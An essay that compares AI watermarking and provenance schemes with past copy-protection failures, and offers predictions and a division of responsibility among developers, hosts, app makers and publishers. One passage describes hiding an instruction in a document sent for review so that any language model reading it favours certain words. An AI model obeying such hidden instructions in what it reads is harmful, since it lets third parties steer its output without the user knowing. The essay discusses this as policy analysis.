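In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, four Microsoft engineers explained why locks on popular works fail (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002). By "darknet" they meant all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. They assumed that some buyers of any mass-market work will obtain it in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if that is possible and interesting, and that fast connections link them. A lock therefore fails if even one buyer gets past it, because that buyer's copy can spread to the other people who want one.

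A rough calculation shows how much the number of buyers matters. If each of N people has a small, independent chance q of breaking a lock and sharing the result, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−qN)

With odds of one in a million and 3 million people, about the number of monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b, the probability is 95%.

DeCSS fits the darknet argument almost perfectly, and Biddle and colleagues used it as their example of "break once, break everywhere". But DVD sales kept growing. The argument predicts whether copies will be available, not whether the seller will lose money. Biddle and colleagues recognised this and advised sellers to compete on price and convenience. They wrote that a shop would probably earn more from unprotected songs than from protected ones. Five years later, EMI tried selling unprotected songs and sold about 10% more albums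 online.

"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" also argues that the speed of sharing matters. Even weak copy protection works if copies stay within small groups of friends, but a perfect sharing network would make even the best protection useless. Denuvo is a partial exception. The internet spreads a cracked game almost instantly, but each game needs its own crack, and most of a game's sales can happen in the few weeks before it is cracked.

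Biddle and colleagues were right that players that enforce watermarks are worse products than players without detectors, and that every detector would contain a key someone could extract. A licence later brought Cinavia, one such watermark, to Blu-ray players, but the films it blocked there still played on laptops.

"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" (2002) described fewer problems with forensic marks than with watermarks that playback devices must detect, because the publisher keeps the key to a forensic mark and a pirate cannot be sure of having removed it. The paper expressed doubt that such a mark would stand up as evidence, since no court had yet dealt with one. Two years later, a watermark on a leaked screener led investigators to the actor Carmine Caridi.

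For open-weight models, the equivalent of the ripped film is a retrained model that has lost its watermark, not an unmarked text.

Claude is a harder test of the darknet argument because Anthropic runs the model itself. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that by late August 2026, less than a month after Anthropic began marking Claude's text, the developer Guillaume Meyer had released a tool that he says removes the watermark. Again, one person had tried to give everyone a way around the protection. But each user must apply the tool to each text, and Anthropic can change its watermark.

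### Where provenance has the advantage

People used DeCSS to watch films on Linux or make backups. Nobody needs to remove a provenance mark for such reasons, because the mark doesn't stop anyone from viewing, copying or selling the work. But a mark can cast suspicion on an honest user whose writing Claude only corrected. Meyer said he wrote his tool because he disliked the way Claude's watermarking works, not to help fraudsters. So some people have respectable reasons for wanting marks gone, though they are probably far fewer than the people who wanted free films.

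Partial coverage is also worth much more for provenance. If a lock holds against 99.99% of a million film buyers, the other 100 can still supply everyone. An unmarked picture does nothing to the marks on other pictures. The share of AI pictures that a detector can recognise is roughly

coverage = share marked × share of marks that survive × true positive rate

Suppose that 80% of AI pictures come from services that mark them, 90% of the marks survive editing, and the detector finds 90% of the surviving marks. The detector will then recognise about 65% of all AI pictures. That rate would be useful to a platform that labels pictures, though it would be hopeless for copy protection on films.

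Companies that offer AI systems are also easier to find than people who copy films at home. Biddle and colleagues noted that early music sites on university and company servers closed after copyright owners sent letters. Napster, the first popular file-sharing service, left the songs on its users' computers but kept a central index, which courts made it police. Napster lost users as the index shrank. Hugging Face and the makers of popular AI apps are as visible as Napster was. However, Napster's successors worked without a central index, and people who want unmarked models could likewise move to less visible sites.

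### Where provenance is worse off

AACS's licensing body could issue new keys, and game publishers can put a new version of Denuvo in their next release. The developer of an open-weight model can't replace a failed watermark in copies people have already downloaded, because those copies keep working without new discs or a server. Tests may also overstate how durable watermarks are. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have no standard test for combinations of changes, such as compressing a model and then retraining it, although users commonly make several changes.

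Unmarked models will also remain available. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image models are already the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and a watermark on the next release will not affect the people who use those models.

The film studios could make manufacturers obey because a DVD player was useless without a key. People don't need a key to run an open model on their computers, or a licensed device to look at a picture. Liu and colleagues describe a scheme in which central banks print a pattern on banknotes that photocopiers detect and won't copy. Only a few companies made the copiers, and the restriction didn't block anything ordinary customers wanted to do. In contrast, any volunteer can write a program that runs AI models.

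Missing marks can also mislead people, a problem that copy protection didn't have. Breaking DVD encryption gave someone a free film but deceived nobody about what the film showed. Suppose AI made half the pictures on a website and a detector recognises 65% of the AI pictures. Out of every 200 pictures, 100 are genuine and 35 are AI pictures that the detector misses, so the lack of a detected mark only lowers the chance that AI made a picture from 50% to 26%. If the picture comes from someone who wants to deceive, a missing mark is almost no evidence that it is genuine.

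WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026) warned that patchy labels would distort how people judge unlabelled material. WITNESS helps people use video to document human rights abuses, so it has particular reason to worry about how people judge genuine footage. A government accused of violence could also use a forged mark to dismiss a real recording.

### What earlier failures can teach

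In *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, Gleichauf and Geer (2024) argued from experience in computer security that a watermark can fail without its owner noticing, which a good defence should not do, and that attackers often spend less than defenders. They advised governments to avoid choices that would be hard to reverse, at least until those governments had decided which threats watermarks should address. They expected the makers of major models to give in to regulators eventually, but did not expect the same of "the open-source models that exist in no jurisdiction".

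Gleichauf and Geer's point about silent failure is convincing, but other parts of their argument are out of date. They assumed that a watermark depends on a secret algorithm, so that one leak would discredit every mark. Google and Mistral have published their methods and keep only the keys secret, so they can change a key after a leak. The leak still casts doubt on earlier detections. Gleichauf and Geer also thought texts under 1,000 words would be difficult, but Mistral now detects more than 90% of intact answers of about 190 words.

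European regulators have partly followed the advice to stay flexible. The European Commission will review the code of practice at least every two years, and the code lets companies use other techniques that are equally effective. The code also requires signatories to give the authorities any detector they shut down without replacing. This should keep old watermarks readable after a company closes, a protection that customers of closed music stores didn't have for their songs.

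In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, the security engineer Alec Muffett compared efforts to keep AI models secret with failed controls on cryptography, copied music and films, and the source code of the Unix operating system. AT&T let universities see the Unix code under strict conditions, which people largely ignored. By Muffett's account, this lasted from about 1975 until about 1995, when the free system Linux became a credible replacement. Muffett concluded that openness eventually wins.

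The control on Unix was leaky but lasted twenty years, which is a long time, and a free alternative did more to end it than the leaks did. Free unmarked models already exist, so Muffett's comparison supports the view that nobody can make marking universal. But Muffett was writing about theft of model weights, and we can learn little from the Unix case about whether people will leave a mark on when it has no downside for them.

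Liu and colleagues think incentives matter more than watermarking technology. Companies fear losing customers to rivals that don't watermark their outputs, although European law now covers those rivals too. One is xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok and had not signed the code in August 2026, according to City AM's *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no ‘silver bullet’*. But users can still switch to an open model on their own computers.

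Liu and colleagues propose letting the person who wants the mark add it. A conference organiser can hide an instruction in a paper sent out for review, telling any language model to favour certain words. If a reviewer gives the paper to a chatbot and submits its answer as the review, the organiser can test the review for those words. This could work even on an open-weight model run at home, because the mark comes from the document, not the software. But it only covers text based on a prepared document. It also requires the model to follow hidden instructions, and developers have good security reasons to prevent that.

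The chairs of the European code make a more modest case for marking. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, defended combining two kinds of mark, since neither is good enough alone. If metadata survives on 40% of pictures and a watermark on 80%, and the losses are independent, at least one survives on

1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 88%

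of them. This is a sound answer to accidents such as screenshots. It doesn't help when someone runs an open model with neither kind of mark, because then both are missing together.

The final code says that "downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed", and it lets developers with open-source licences simply advise users not to remove metadata. It also notes that a program on a user's own computer may be unable to keep a signing key secret. Signatories do promise not to offer or advertise tools for removing marks, which should keep such tools out of established companies' products.

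WITNESS urged the drafters to keep the measure that asked developers to mark open weights, because otherwise no duty would apply to private use at any stage. It proposed that developers embed a mark, people who retrain a model preserve it where they can, and hosts check that it is still there or add one. WITNESS was right about the gap, but its main example was people who deliberately spread disinformation, who are the users most likely to choose an unmarked version of a model.

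### Five predictions

The history of copy protection supports some predictions specific enough to fail.

If a developer releases a popular open-weight language model with a watermark in its weights before the end of 2028, an effectively unmarked version will be public within 90 days. "Effectively unmarked" means that the developer's own detector, set to a false positive rate of 1%, finds the mark in fewer than half of the version's 200-token texts. DeCSS, the AACS keys and the retraining experiments all support this prediction, and someone may also erase the mark accidentally. The prediction is wrong if such a model reaches a million downloads and no public version meets this definition within the 90 days.

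Few developers will voluntarily embed watermarks in their models' weights. SDMI and region-free DVD players show how little manufacturers gain from a restriction that customers don't want. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance techniques in the technical reports of 16 prominent open models, though they caution that developers may use such techniques without reporting them. Of the ten most downloaded open language models released in 2027, at most three will have a documented watermark in their weights by the end of that year.

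Services will change much faster. AI Central's *What Counts as AI-Generated?* reports that an audit of 50 generative AI systems found invisible watermarks in only eight. A similar audit of widely used services in Europe at the end of 2027 should find them in at least 25. RealNetworks and the companies that broke the GPL mostly gave in once someone could sue them, and AI services are just as easy to find. If the count is below 25, the threat of fines will have had less effect than expected.

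Regulators will penalise suppliers, not private users. Anti-circumvention cases followed the same pattern. Poland's AI enforcement office, which opened on 28 October 2026, can inspect companies, order them to stop using a system and impose fines, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Until the end of 2028, every published penalty for missing machine-readable marks under European or Californian law will fall on someone who offers a system, model or platform to others. One final penalty against a person who only ran an unmarked model at home would disprove this.

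Enforcing provenance will harm some honest users, as copy protection repeatedly harmed paying customers. The watermarks on two screener discs, for example, pointed to well-known people after someone else had handled the discs. By the end of 2028, at least one school, publisher or employer will publicly withdraw an accusation that relied mainly on a text watermark.

The prediction about services is the least certain because the European marking standards are still unfinished, according to 凤凰网科技, and small firms may wait for them. The prediction about private users is the safest, since regulators would struggle even to find a violation.

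### Who should answer for unmarked content

Six groups could take some responsibility for provenance, and each can control something different.

| Who | What they can do | What they miss | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Embed a mark, or supply marking software that is on by default | Retrained models and other software | Printer makers |
| Hosting platform | Refuse or remove models that don't mark their output | Earlier downloads and other sites | Websites that removed DeCSS |
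| App maker | Mark everything its service produces | People who run a model themselves | Licensed makers of DVD players |
| Online platform | Preserve and show marks, investigate suspicious accounts | Unmarked content and private messages | Napster under court orders |
| Publisher of the content | Disclose the use of AI and answer for deception | Anonymous accounts | Academy voters who signed for screeners |
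| Maker of authentic content | Sign the original | Genuine content that nobody signed | None of the copy protection cases |

A model's developer can help the most companies at once. Borak (2026), in *Anthropic’s new watermarking could let AI businesses outsource EU compliance*, observed that Anthropic's watermarking could help businesses that build on Claude meet their own duties. This works well while Anthropic runs the model. If a business downloads and retrains an open model, the developer can't know whether the mark survived, and it would be unfair to hold the developer responsible for the result.

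It is better to place the main duty on the app maker, which chooses the model, controls the software and sees the output before the customer does. Regulators can also easily test what it sells. European law already gives it this duty. The cost falls hardest on small companies, which is a good reason to ask model developers for easy-to-use marking tools.

Hosts can make unmarked models harder to find, but a strict duty to do so could lead them to remove many lawful research models while determined users find copies elsewhere. Asking hosts to act on specific complaints would do less damage. Online platforms can do more to help readers, because they can keep metadata that would otherwise be lost during upload.

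The person who publishes a forgery is the most blameworthy, whatever model they used. Holding publishers responsible for deception also avoids punishing someone who generates unmarked pictures and shows them to nobody. This works for newspapers, advertisers and political campaigns, which have names and reputations, but it works badly for anonymous accounts. Investigators then need payment records, platform data or witnesses to find the person responsible, as they did when the watermark on a film screener identified only an office.

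Signatures on authentic content avoid the problem of open models. A city government can sign its emergency notices, and a forger can't produce its signature with any model unless the signing key leaks. The signer also benefits directly, unlike someone asked to mark AI output. Gleichauf and Geer consider the technical problem solved for documents whose signers accept a visible signature. Support is growing too. C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, though adoption was uneven, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*.

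Signatures suit institutions better than individuals. Someone who films police violence may not have a device that signs recordings, or may need to stay anonymous, and viewers who come to expect signatures could dismiss the recording. WITNESS therefore asked that provenance records exclude personal information by default. A record could then show which device or program made a recording without naming the person who made it, but this protects the person only if nobody can trace the device to them.
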